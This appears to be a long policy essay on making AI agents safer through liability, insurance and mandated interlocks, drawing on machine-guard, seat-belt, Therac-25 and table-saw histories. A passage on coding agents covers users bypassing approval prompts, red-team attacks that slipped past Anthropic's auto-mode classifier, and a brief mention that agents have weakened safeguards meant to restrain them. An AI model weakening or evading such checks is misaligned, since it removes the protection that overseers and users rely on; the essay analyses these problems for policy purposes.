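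It is better evidence of how quickly a company can lose the ability to pay. A $150 million funding round in 2023 valued the company at $1 billion. Five families, including Garcia's, settled before the bankruptcy. Under American law, a bankruptcy filing generally halts lawsuits against the company, and secured lenders are paid before accident victims. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early filings about how the court would treat the remaining suits. A developer that could pay for any harm when it designed its product may have little left by the time a court rules.

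The lawsuits may still have improved the product. After families sued, Character.AI added messages directing users to mental health resources and stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Both changes came only after the deaths that led to the suits, and the suits may not have been the only reason for them, since Senate Democrats were also investigating the company.

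The largest developers, by contrast, could pay for accidents of this size. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, or more than $11 million an hour. An hour's profit would have paid for the $10 million fraud, and about nine hours' profit would have met Hugging Face's $100 million demand. OpenAI and Anthropic have depended more on investors, who have repeatedly given them new money. A large developer's incentive to prevent such accidents is weak only if the harm stays hidden, nobody can trace it or the law doesn't cover it.

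The losses from a catastrophe could exceed even these resources. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a catastrophe that causes about $100 billion of direct damage and erases several trillion dollars of economic output, partly because insurers suddenly withdraw their cover. Alphabet's 2024 profits would pay for only the direct damage. A developer that relied on investors might also lose their support after the disaster, when the victims needed the money.

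### Making payment more likely

A duty to report incidents would help victims who don't know they have been harmed. Trout and colleagues want governments to require disclosure of severe AI incidents, as American securities regulators already do for serious cyberattacks on listed companies. They also propose a voluntary, anonymous database like the one NASA runs for aviation. Engineers could learn from its anonymous reports, but victims couldn't use them to sue.

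Courts could also increase the damages in the cases they see. If developers pay for only half of the harm they cause, doubling each award would restore the full incentive and make design C worthwhile again, but it is hard to estimate how much harm stays hidden. A simpler rule would increase damages only when the developer knew of an incident and concealed it. That would encourage prompt reporting, but it would do nothing about incidents the developer never found. Neither kind of increase works on a company that has already run out of money.

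Finding incidents depends on records. If developers logged every tool call with the identity of the agent that made it, a court could see which agent did what. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a developer can be made to hand over evidence, but only if it exists. Agents could also identify their developer to each website they visit, much as cars carry number plates, but criminals who run their own copy of an open model would remove this identification.

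Joint liability helps when several companies are possible defendants. In *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case, two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot had injured his eye. The court required each hunter to prove that he hadn't caused the injury, and held both liable when neither could. A similar rule would help the supplier whose bank details leaked, but only if all three developers had been careless. The rule would be hard to justify if two of them had good safeguards.

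Joint liability can also give victims a defendant with money. Garcia sued Google as well as Character.AI, and Google was part of the settlement. A model supplier that was jointly liable for the start-up's $10 million fraud would have a reason to insist on a payment cap before supplying the model. It might also refuse to deal with small companies whose products it couldn't inspect.

A minimum capital rule would deal with judgment-proof companies directly. The law could forbid the sale of an agent that might do $10 million of harm unless its developer held enough assets to pay for that harm. But many start-ups with useful products would have to leave the market. The rule would force out fewer of them if the required capital depended on how much the agent could lose. A start-up with $1 million could then qualify by limiting its agent so that no fraud could exceed that sum, and would therefore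 have a reason to build an interlock before release.

### Insurance as a check on design

Compulsory insurance would let the start-up stay in the market without holding $10 million itself. Suppose an insurer charges exactly the expected harm: $500,000 for design A, $200,000 for B and $40,000 for C. Adding the cost of care brings the start-up's totals to $500,000, $300,000 and $290,000, the same as for a developer that paid for all its harm, so it chooses C. Real insurers also charge for their own costs and profit. If that adds 30% to each premium, C becomes $58,000 cheaper than B instead of $10,000 cheaper.

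This works only if the insurer knows which design it is insuring. If it charged every developer the same premium, the start-up would save nothing by fitting a payment cap and would choose A. Shavell likewise concluded in 1986 that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe it but may reduce care when they can't.

Interlocks suit insurance because insurers can test them. Before issuing a policy, an insurer could send the agent forged invoices and refuse cover if any payment gets through. It could also require the developer to keep the payment check running, and refuse a claim if someone had switched it off. But refusing the claim would leave the victim with nothing. Many countries solve this problem in motor insurance by making the insurer pay the victim and then letting it recover the money from the driver.

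*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) models when insurance reduces harm overall. An insured company has less reason to be careful because its insurer will pay, which economists call *moral hazard*. The insurer can counteract this by pricing each risk separately, leaving part of the loss with the company, monitoring the company, or making safeguards a condition of cover. Harm falls if these efforts improve care by more than moral hazard reduces it. Judgment-proof companies are well suited to this approach because they already take too little care without insurance.

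Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people outside the company's own market, and less with small losses and accidents to customers, because customers already put some pressure on sellers. For the most advanced AI, he suggests requiring developers to get catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. He would not let a developer meet this requirement through an insurer it owned alone. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this market, though it did not fund the paper.

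The bookkeeping start-up falls between these cases. Payment fraud is a routine risk, but the losses would hit small firms that didn't choose the agent, and the start-up can't afford to compensate them. The case for compulsory insurance is therefore stronger here than for the furniture maker, which bought its agent and would lose its own money.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). As Trout summarises their evidence, insurers have failed to control moral hazard, charged too little to win customers, and encouraged policyholders to complete checklists or hide information to avoid liability. An insurer competing for start-ups might accept a signed statement that a payment check exists instead of testing the check. If it also advised them to keep quiet about incidents, victims would be even less likely to discover the harm.

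These objections seem less serious for payment checks than for catastrophes. Testing with forged invoices costs little, and an insurer that charges too little to cover payment fraud will soon notice its losses. An insurer that underestimates the risk of a catastrophe could make a profit for years before finding out. Trout's proposal therefore relies on insurers most for catastrophes, where they have the least experience to help them correct their mistakes.

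Insurers don't yet do much to price the risk from agents. Trout and colleagues report that most of this risk falls under ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies that neither mention agents nor charge for them. Almost half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. If a policy covers an agent without pricing the risk, the developer is insured but gets no discount for fitting an interlock.

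Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A start-up whose policy has such an exclusion has only its own assets at risk, as it would without insurance. A few insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025, for example, Armilla began selling cover, backed by Lloyd's underwriters, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Trout and colleagues describe the cover available for agents so far as early and inconsistent.

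Past claims are a poor basis for pricing this cover, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. Trout and colleagues propose setting premiums by test results and by the safeguards a developer has fitted, so an effective interlock would immediately save the developer money. They advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by flaws in the underlying models, because three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments and a single flaw could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. An insurer could still cover losses from a faulty payment check that the start-up had built itself, but if a flaw in the model affected every customer, the victims would again depend on what the start-up or its supplier could pay.

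## Whether required interlocks stay in place and up to date

An inspector or insurer who tests a payment check learns only how the agent behaves on the day of the test. The case for mandates also assumes that interlocks keep working after the sale and that regulators can keep their rules up to date.

### Bypassed guards in German workshops

In 2004, Germany's accident insurers surveyed people who knew metalworking companies well about how often workers disable machine guards. About two-thirds of the respondents were inspectors or company safety engineers. *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports the average estimates from 940 questionnaires. Respondents thought that workers had permanently disabled 14% of guards and temporarily disabled another 23%, and that this caused about a quarter of accidents. These figures are opinions rather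 than counts, and the safety engineers' own estimate of the combined share was lower, at just under a third.

Inspectors also completed detailed forms on 202 cases of tampering that they found or heard about during visits. The full report, available from DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, is discouraging for supporters of mandates. More than half of the machines dated from 1995 or later, and about half carried the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets European safety law. That law already required guards that were not easy to bypass. Yet disabling one took 12 minutes on average, and about three-quarters of cases did not require great effort such as making or buying a special tool or key.

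Workers who disabled guards mostly did so to get their work done. In the larger survey, 43% of the reasons given concerned time, such as working faster or meeting production targets. Operators of the 202 machines also wanted a better view of the work. Among the machines whose guards were disabled for set-up or automatic running, 30 to 40% had no safe way to do that task with the guard working. Workers who disabled a guard for one task usually left it disabled afterwards. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the resulting danger at 2.5 and inspectors rated it at 4.2.

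The insurers repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022 with 839 respondents from many industries. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports estimates that people had disabled safeguards on 27% of machines overall and 40% in wood and metal companies such as the furniture maker. The earlier survey counted guards rather than machines, so these figures can't show whether the problem has shrunk since 2004, though most respondents thought it had. Even so, EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports an estimate of 10,000 injuries a year from tampering.

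People are more likely to disable guards that get in their way. In the later survey, 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently disabled movable guards, such as interlocked doors. Only 15% said this of devices such as light barriers and pressure mats, which DGUV says workers generally find less of a hindrance. The door switch on a microwave oven doesn't get in the way, because a cook has no reason to run the oven with the door open.

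Even a modest chance that an interlock is bypassed can change how designs rank. In the bookkeeping example, design C (a payment cap and second approval) costs $290,000 in care and expected harm, compared with $300,000 for design B (instructions and monitoring). If there is a 27% chance that the bookkeeping company switches the cap off, which raises the risk of fraud from 0.4% to B's 2%, the expected cost of C rises to about $333,000. B is better than C whenever the chance of bypassing is above about 6%. Confirming changed bank accounts would cost about $232,000 with the same 27% chance of bypassing, and would still be the best choice.

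### The car that wouldn't start

American drivers bypassed a required interlock and then got Congress to abolish the requirement. Few of them wore seat belts in the early 1970s. From January 1972, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, required new cars to have either automatic protection, such as air bags, or a warning light and buzzer. Nearly all manufacturers chose the buzzer. Drivers silenced it by knotting the belt or fastening it behind them.

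According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), the regulator responded with an interlock. From 15 August 1973, a new car without automatic protection would not start until the people in the front seats had put on their belts. The system checked that they sat down before fastening the belts, so the old tricks no longer worked.

The regulator had done little testing. In the one earlier study it had funded, rental-car drivers wore seat belts on 56% of trips with an interlock and on about 50% with only a buzzer. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own cars.

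At first the interlock worked much better than that study suggested. The Transportation Research Board reports that belt use in 19 cities was about 28% in 1973 models with buzzers and 67% in 1974 models with interlocks. Belt use then fell as drivers disconnected the system or found ways around it. Others complained to Congress. The House of Representatives voted overwhelmingly for a ban, according to Automotive Fleet's *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* (1974). On 27 October 1974, fourteen months after the rule took effect, a new law forbade the regulator to require interlocks, or warning buzzers that lasted more than eight seconds. A later study found that the eight-second reminder had no significant effect on belt use.

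The seat-belt interlock annoyed drivers on every trip, even when they only wanted to move the car a few metres, and most of them never had the kind of crash it was meant for. Making it harder to defeat probably added to the anger. By 2025, after states had required people to wear belts and habits had changed, belt use had reached 91%, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, so the same interlock would inconvenience far fewer drivers today. A required interlock on agents is therefore more likely to last if it blocks something few users want to do, such as paying an unknown account without checking it.

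### The Therac-25

Manufacturers sometimes remove interlocks themselves. The predecessors of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had hardware interlocks, and their software mainly made them more convenient to operate. In the Therac-25, the manufacturer removed many of these interlocks and relied almost entirely on software for safety, according to Computing Cases' *System Safety*.

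*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) established that the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, between June 1985 and January 1987. In two cases, the operator corrected an entry quickly and the software missed part of the change. An earlier model contained the same programming error, but its hardware interlocks prevented overdoses.

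The manufacturer's first safety analysis of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine left out the software, and when patients were hurt, investigators at first looked only for hardware faults, according to Wilfrid Laurier University's *The Therac-25 Incidents*. The eventual fix included a separate circuit that measured the radiation and shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. Leveson and Turner note that this circuit protected against software errors as well as hardware failures.

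This history partly supports mandates, because the manufacturer chose to give up working safeguards. But a loosely worded mandate, such as one that required only "adequate safety mechanisms," might have accepted the Therac-25's software.

A payment check has to be software, but a rule could require it to be independent of the agent. Ma and Schmid's separate executor, which alone can reach the email service, would meet such a rule, but a check that runs inside the agent's program with the same credentials would not. A safeguard can also seem independent when it isn't. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a thirty-year retrospective, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

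### Approval prompts and the users who skip them

Most evidence about how people treat safeguards on agents comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked for permission by default before it changed a file or ran a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

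Anthropic tested whether people pay attention to permission requests by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own code, and Anthropic was promoting a replacement for permission requests, but neither point explains why the refusal rate fell as the session went on.

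Programmers describe the same fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% approved them by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". However, 77% in the survey said they looked more closely when a request involved writing or deleting files or gaining extra privileges.

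Many users avoid permission requests altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose with experience.

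*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Some users had switched off a sandbox because it blocked legitimate work, such as running tests, and the software kept offering to run the failed command without it. German workers disabled guards for much the same reason. The reports show how users come to give up a safeguard, but not how often agents cause damage. Agents have also sometimes weakened the safeguards meant to restrain them.

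Developers have responded by having agents ask for permission less often. Anthropic found that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). This works only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly. Anthropic has since added "auto mode", in which another AI model reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with 1,053 testers. OpenAI's coding agent has a similar mode called Auto-review.

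Auto mode isn't a full interlock, because users can switch it off and the reviewing model missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Even so, the comparison weakens the case for a law requiring human approval of every action.

Asking a person only about suspicious actions doesn't solve the problem either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. In one version, a model reviewed 18 actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. But according to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the results, people across the experiment explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the task.

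Approval may still work for the invoice agent if requests are rare. If five of the furniture maker's 300 monthly invoices come from new accounts, an employee has to check five payments instead of 300. Anthropic's figures offer some support for this, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users clearly don't approve plans by reflex, although the higher rejection rate may be because plans contain more to disagree with.

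### Six years for a standard, five months for a product

The European Union's experience with standards for the AI Act suggests that detailed rules can be slow to develop. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. ChatGPT was released 17 months later. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several of the standards are now expected only by April 2027, almost six years after the committee was created, and that the Commission is drafting guidelines in case they are late again.

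Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that no existing international standard covered. In October 2025 the standards bodies decided to save time by skipping the final vote on any draft whose consultation went well. They would address comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first version may therefore contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

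The EU has postponed the main high-risk duties, partly to wait for these standards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and have achieved only a delay. She objects to how much the law demands as well as to its timing, so finishing the standards sooner wouldn't satisfy her.

Products change much faster. Anthropic released a preview of auto mode on 24 March 2026 and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August, less than five months after the preview, it became the default for new sessions on most subscriptions, so a model's approval replaced a person's as the standard safeguard in a leading product.

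If a regulator had ruled in early 2026 that a person must approve every command, by August the rule would have prevented developers from replacing human approval, which caught 14% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, with a safeguard that caught 89%. Liability would have let them make the change.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to regulators. Writing the first standards for a new field takes longer than revising them, and much of the AI Act work concerns processes such as risk management, which don't change with each product. But the delay shows that legislators shouldn't rely on a large committee to specify the safeguards for each generation of agents.

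### Rules that fix the goal

The microwave oven rule contains both a *design rule*, which requires a specific feature, and a *performance rule*, which requires a result but leaves the method open. Performance rules should last longer because they don't depend on a particular technology.

In the period that the first German survey covered, European machine law set the goal that nobody should be able to bypass a guard easily, and a technical standard defined "easily" as by hand or with a readily available object, such as a screw, a coin or a piece of sheet metal. DGUV notes that a draft amendment in 2005 added screwdrivers, pliers and spare keys. The standards body could therefore respond to new methods of tampering without changing the law. However, the number of disabled guards shows that a good goal isn't enough without checks in the workshop.

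Another weakness of performance rules is that they can allow poor technology until companies adopt something better. In 1984 the US government ordered carmakers to phase in protection that worked without any action by the occupant, but didn't specify the technology. Many began with shoulder belts that moved into place automatically. These were cumbersome, and most versions had a separate lap belt that people had to fasten by hand. Those who didn't could slide under the shoulder belt in a crash. Within a few years the industry moved to air bags, which the rule also allowed and Congress eventually made compulsory, the Transportation Research Board recounts.

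For agents, a performance rule might require a payment system to stop at least 95% of the fraudulent requests in a test. The regulator could update the test as attacks changed, and would have to keep its contents secret so that developers couldn't prepare for its specific cases. Auto mode's history suggests such tests are feasible. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode and shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened it. Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks Anthropic had never seen, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

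A design rule is still reasonable where the danger changes slowly. Agents may change a lot in two years, but they will probably still pay invoices through bank accounts. A rule requiring confirmation of first payments applies at the bank's end, so it works for any model. A rule about how the model should reason or ask for permission would become outdated much sooner. Even the payment rule would need a review date, in case a better way of verifying accounts appears.

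### Designing against bypassing

Supporters of mandates can reply that people bypass interlocks because manufacturers design them badly. Germany's accident insurers trace most tampering to poorly designed safeguards that get in the way of work, according to Mining Report's *Playing Dangerously with Fire*. Respondents to the later German survey most often recommended "intelligent safeguards", such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine part and controls that detect tampering.

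The first remedy is to make the safeguard less of a nuisance. A machine can have a slow mode for set-up, so that workers don't have to disable the guard to see what they are doing. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds a coding agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as before and the user had to step in less often. An invoice agent could prepare a day's payments and present only the unusual ones for approval.

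The other remedy is to make the safeguard harder to remove. Auto mode, for instance, ignores user-granted permissions so broad that almost any command could run without review. A builder that runs the payment check on its own servers could require two managers to approve turning it off, and could log the change. But if a safeguard irritates people, making it harder to bypass may lead them to get it abolished sooner. The seat belt interlock was hard to bypass, and its opponents got rid of it through Congress.

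The law can give manufacturers a reason to do this work. European machinery law requires them to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which a technical standard defines as use that the designer didn't intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour. Switching off a slow or irritating check is highly predictable. An inspector could therefore refuse to approve a payment check that anyone can disable with one click, even if it works well when it is on.

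The same principle can apply in a liability case. In 19 of the 202 German cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown people how to disable the guard, and in ten the manufacturer had supplied the means. Developers of agents also supply the modes that skip permission checks. A developer that knows a quarter of sessions start in such a mode can hardly argue that it didn't foresee people using it. But it could argue that the user chose the mode after a clear warning, or ran the agent on an isolated computer where it could do little damage. A court might then divide the loss between them.

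A developer that expects to pay part of that loss has a reason to build a check that customers will leave on. A mandate gives the developer the same reason only if the inspector tests for bypassing as well as fraud. Neither liability nor a mandate can do much about a deployer that runs an open model with its own software and never installs a check, so in that case the safeguard has to be at the bank.

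## Which has produced safer designs in other industries

Table saws come closest to a direct comparison of mandates and liability, because Americans tried to use both to get the same safety device onto the same product. In most other industries that economists have studied, only one of the two changed at a time.

### A brake that detects skin

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a table, and the user pushes the wood into it by hand. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent attorney, developed a brake called SawStop. It puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Skin conducts electricity better than dry wood, so touching the blade changes the signal and releases an aluminium block that jams the blade. The blade stops within a few milliseconds and drops below the table, and the user typically gets a small cut instead of losing a finger.

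Gass showed the brake to several large manufacturers, including Ryobi in 2000, but none adopted it. His company, SawStop, began selling saws in 2004, according to NPR's *After years of trying, the U.S. government may finally mandate safer table saws* (2024). Its cheapest saw costs $899, several hundred dollars more than a comparable saw without the brake. The other manufacturers objected to the licence terms as well as the cost. Their trade group complained that SawStop wanted 8% of the retail price of every saw, according to Pro Tool Reviews' *Power Tool Institute (PTI) on Table Saw Safety Standards*.

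Unlike a blade guard, the brake doesn't block the user's view of the cut, so people have less reason to disable it. But wet wood or metal can set it off, and each time it fires, the owner has to buy a new cartridge for about $95 and usually a new blade. The saw therefore has an override for cutting these materials, and the override turns off whenever the saw restarts.

### The Osorio verdict

In April 2005 Carlos Osorio badly injured his hand on a Ryobi saw that his employer, a flooring contractor, had bought for $179. He sued Ryobi over the saw's design. Gass testified that the brake would have added less than $150 to the price, and the jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million. It also found him 35% to blame. He had not used the blade guard and had removed the fence that guides the wood. His fault didn't reduce the award, because the jury also held Ryobi liable under a Massachusetts warranty rule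 that works much like strict liability.

Ryobi argued on appeal that a saw with the brake would be a different product, heavier, more expensive and harder to carry. The court upheld the verdict in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* (Torruella, 2011). The jury could weigh the extra cost and weight against the danger, and Osorio didn't have to prove that the brake's benefits exceeded its cost. His claim could succeed even though no major manufacturer used the brake. Victims have to prove more in states that require a reasonable alternative design.

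Later victims could not count on the same result. In August 2012 an Illinois jury found for Ryobi in a similar case brought by a man who had lost several fingers. An appeals court reversed the verdict (Wheeler, 2014, *SawStop Table Saw Litigation*).

The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) proposed a rule in 2023, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws*, whose estimates help explain why the Osorio verdict changed so little. The table compares the injury costs that a brake would prevent over a saw's life with the cost of building and maintaining the brake, excluding royalties.

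| Type of saw | Injury costs prevented per saw | Cost of the brake per saw |
|---|---|---|
| Bench (small and portable) | $3,153 | $311 to $769 |
| Contractor (larger, for workshops) | $5,175 | $504 to $1,185 |
| Cabinet (heaviest) | $11,579 | $556 to $1,237 |

A bench saw manufacturer that expected to pay a quarter of those injury costs would have had good reason to fit the brake, even at the highest estimate of its cost. At the lowest estimate, a tenth would have been enough. But bench saw injuries cost about $2.2 billion a year, so paying a tenth of that would mean nearly 150 awards as large as Osorio's every year. The manufacturers probably expected to pay far less.

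Osorio also alleged that the manufacturers had a shared understanding that if one of them adopted the brake, the others would face greater liability for leaving it out, and that none adopted it for this reason. The appeals court didn't decide whether this was true. But wherever courts treat a rival's safer product as evidence of a defect, an industry has an incentive to hold back safety devices. A company still has reason to introduce one if it expects to gain customers from it.

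At least one manufacturer, Bosch, developed an alternative. It was working on its own skin-sensing saw during the Osorio case and showed it to the public nearly five years later, according to the magazine Fine Homebuilding. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, but so may the prospect of a federal rule. SawStop accused Bosch of infringing its patents, and in January 2017 a US trade agency barred Bosch from importing or selling the saw. SawStop's new owner later allowed sales, but Bosch never brought the saw back to the American market.

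By 2011 SawStop had become reluctant to license the brake. Gass told another manufacturer, Grizzly, that royalties would earn his company less than selling the same number of saws, according to letters published by the tool blog ToolGuyd. He promised to license the brake to every manufacturer if the government required such devices. A company that fears liability can adopt a safety device only if it can buy the device or invent another, and SawStop's patents made both difficult for much of this period.

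### Twenty-two years without a rule

In April 2003, Gass and his partners asked CPSC to require this kind of safety system. According to CPSC, the commissioners voted on 11 July 2006 to start work on a rule, but four days later the agency no longer had enough commissioners to act. It published its first formal notice in October 2011, six days after the Osorio appeal decision, and full proposals in 2017 and 2023.

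The commission proposed a performance rule. A tester would move an artificial finger towards the blade at one metre a second, and the saw could cut it no deeper than 3.5 millimetres. Safety engineers had found that cuts deeper than 4 millimetres tend to need complicated treatment, and the commission subtracted half a millimetre because the artificial finger has no outer layer of skin. In the commission's tests, SawStop's saw made cuts of 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres and Bosch's, which pulled the blade down without stopping it, made cuts of 1.8 to 2.5, so the rule would have allowed either method.

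CPSC estimated the rule's net benefits at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. Those totals appear to leave out the commission's own 10% reduction for injuries that the brake wouldn't prevent. Applying it lowers the range to about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion, so the estimated benefits still exceed the costs.

A more serious doubt was how much the brake would add to the improved blade guard that new saws had come with since 2010 under a voluntary industry standard. A CPSC study of injuries in 2017 found that saws with the old guard were about seven times as risky as saws with the new one. If so, the industry was already solving much of the problem, and the brake would prevent fewer injuries.

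But hospital emergency departments treated about 30,000 blade injuries in both 2010 and 2021. If half the saws in use had the new guard by the end of that period, and the guard made them seven times safer, injuries per saw should have fallen by about 43%, but CPSC found no significant change. Its staff said in *Table Saw Update 2019* (2019) that they couldn't explain the conflict and recommended more research.

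More careful people may have bought the newer saws, which would make the new guard look more effective than it is. Users also take guards off. In the manufacturers' accident data, more than half of the injured people whose saws came with the new guard had removed it. The 2023 proposal relied on the injury trend, though by its own account the rule's costs might slightly exceed its benefits if the 2017 study was right.

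Much of the opposition concerned prices and patents. CPSC expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, to at least $400. In February 2024 SawStop promised to give up its most important remaining patent, which lasts until 2033, if the rule took effect. Three months later it sued Felder, which makes a rival system that retracts the blade before anyone touches it. Commissioners Feldman and Dziak (2024) said the lawsuit showed that SawStop intended to act as a "gatekeeper".

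The commission dropped the rule in August 2025, when Peter Feldman was its chairman, according to ENR's *Safety Commission Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Rule*. It published the formal withdrawal in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 September, more than 22 years after the petition.

Few table saws have the brake. SawStop had sold "tens of thousands" in the United States by 2024, according to NPR, and about ten million table saws were in use in 2021, so no more than about 1% have it. But many large construction companies require such saws, ENR reports. American employers generally have to insure their workers against injury regardless of fault, so a serious accident can raise their costs even if nobody was careless. The companies' choice fits the economic argument for strict liability, although here the buyers face the cost, not the manufacturers.

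Neither lawsuits nor a mandate got SawStop's brake onto ordinary saws. For lawsuits to succeed, victims would have had to win far more money, and manufacturers would have needed access to the patents. A mandate could have solved the patent problem, since SawStop had promised to cooperate, but supporters never got one through the commission.

### Child-resistant lighters

Mandates have a better record where regulators completed them. Before the United States regulated disposable cigarette lighters, children under five who played with lighters started fires that killed about 150 people a year. Since July 1994, new disposable lighters have had to be hard for small children to operate. Testers give children aged about three and a half to four a substitute lighter that makes a sound or shows a light instead of a flame, and at least 85% of the children must fail to operate it. Manufacturers can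 choose the mechanism.

*Study of the Effectiveness of the US Safety Standard for Child Resistant Cigarette Lighters* (Smith, Greene and Singh, 2002) compared children under five, whom the rule was meant to stop, with older children, who could still work most lighters. A simple count of fires before and after 1994 would have been misleading, because people were also smoking less and installing more smoke alarms. Changes in smoking should affect both age groups in much the same way.

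Among fires that children started with lighters, the share started by under-fives fell from 71% in 1985–87 to 48% in 1997–99. The researchers calculated that fires started by the younger children fell by 58% relative to those started by older children. Applying that reduction to national figures, they estimated that the rule prevented about 3,300 fires and 100 deaths in 1998.

The study has limits. The researchers worked for CPSC, which wrote the rule, and their data came from selected fire departments. The comparison also can't separate the rule's effect from that of lawsuits, because both pressed manufacturers to protect the same young children. In *Griggs v. BIC Corp.* (1992), a federal appeals court had held that a lighter company could be negligent for failing to make its lighters childproof, even though it never meant children to use them. Still, the fall is large, and the rule applied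 to every manufacturer on the same date, including those that a victim might have been unable to find or sue.

Lighters also suited a mandate because people use them up quickly, so most of the old ones were gone within a few years of the rule. A bench saw lasts about ten years and a cabinet saw about 24, so a rule requiring brakes on new saws would have taken decades to reach every workshop.

### Lawn mowers that stop

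The American rule for walk-behind lawn mowers requires an interlock in the strict sense. On mowers made since mid-1982, the blade can turn only while the user holds down a control on the handle, and it must stop within three seconds of release. The blade has therefore stopped by the time someone walks round to clear wet grass from the chute.

Before the rule, mower blades injured about 77,000 Americans a year, according to a figure a federal appeals court cited in *Southland Mower Co. v. CPSC* (1980). CPSC predicted that the rule would prevent or reduce the severity of about 60,000 of these injuries once every mower complied, but this forecast isn't evidence of what the rule achieved.

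Measuring the effect is harder than it was for lighters. Totals for all mower injuries include burns, thrown stones and accidents with riding mowers, none of which the rule was meant to prevent. Old mowers also stayed in use for years. A fair test would compare blade injuries from walk-behind mowers with injuries from machines the rule didn't cover, and account for how many complying mowers people owned each year.

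The mower rule is better evidence that a regulator can put an interlock on almost every new product in a market. In 1981 Congress told CPSC to accept a simpler version that stops the whole engine, as long as the user has to restart it by hand. That made the rule cheaper to obey, which may be one reason it lasted when the 1974 seat belt interlock did not. Users can still defeat the control by tying it to the handle, so counting the mowers with an interlock overstates how many people it protects.

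### Liability and research spending

Studies of liability usually measure invention or accidents, not whether a product has a particular safety feature. The result most favourable to liability comes from *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993), which used insurance data to compare American manufacturers with different liability costs in the early 1980s. At the average level, liability costs raised research spending as a share of sales by about 15%. At low and moderate levels, companies with higher liability costs did more research and introduced more new products, but at very high levels the effect reversed.

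The increase was greater for research into products than into manufacturing processes. This supports the case for liability, because a company worried about design-defect claims would likely work on its designs. But the figures don't show how much of the research went into safety. Companies that make dangerous products may also differ from others in ways the data didn't capture.

Liability can also encourage safer designs when it falls on a product's user. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that after some American states limited what patients could win from doctors and hospitals, inventors there patented fewer medical devices, especially in fields where patients sued most often. A hospital that expects to pay for its mistakes will pay more for equipment that prevents them. Similarly, a bookkeeping company that had to compensate its clients for every bad payment would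 have a reason to look for an agent with a check on its payments.

### Medical implants

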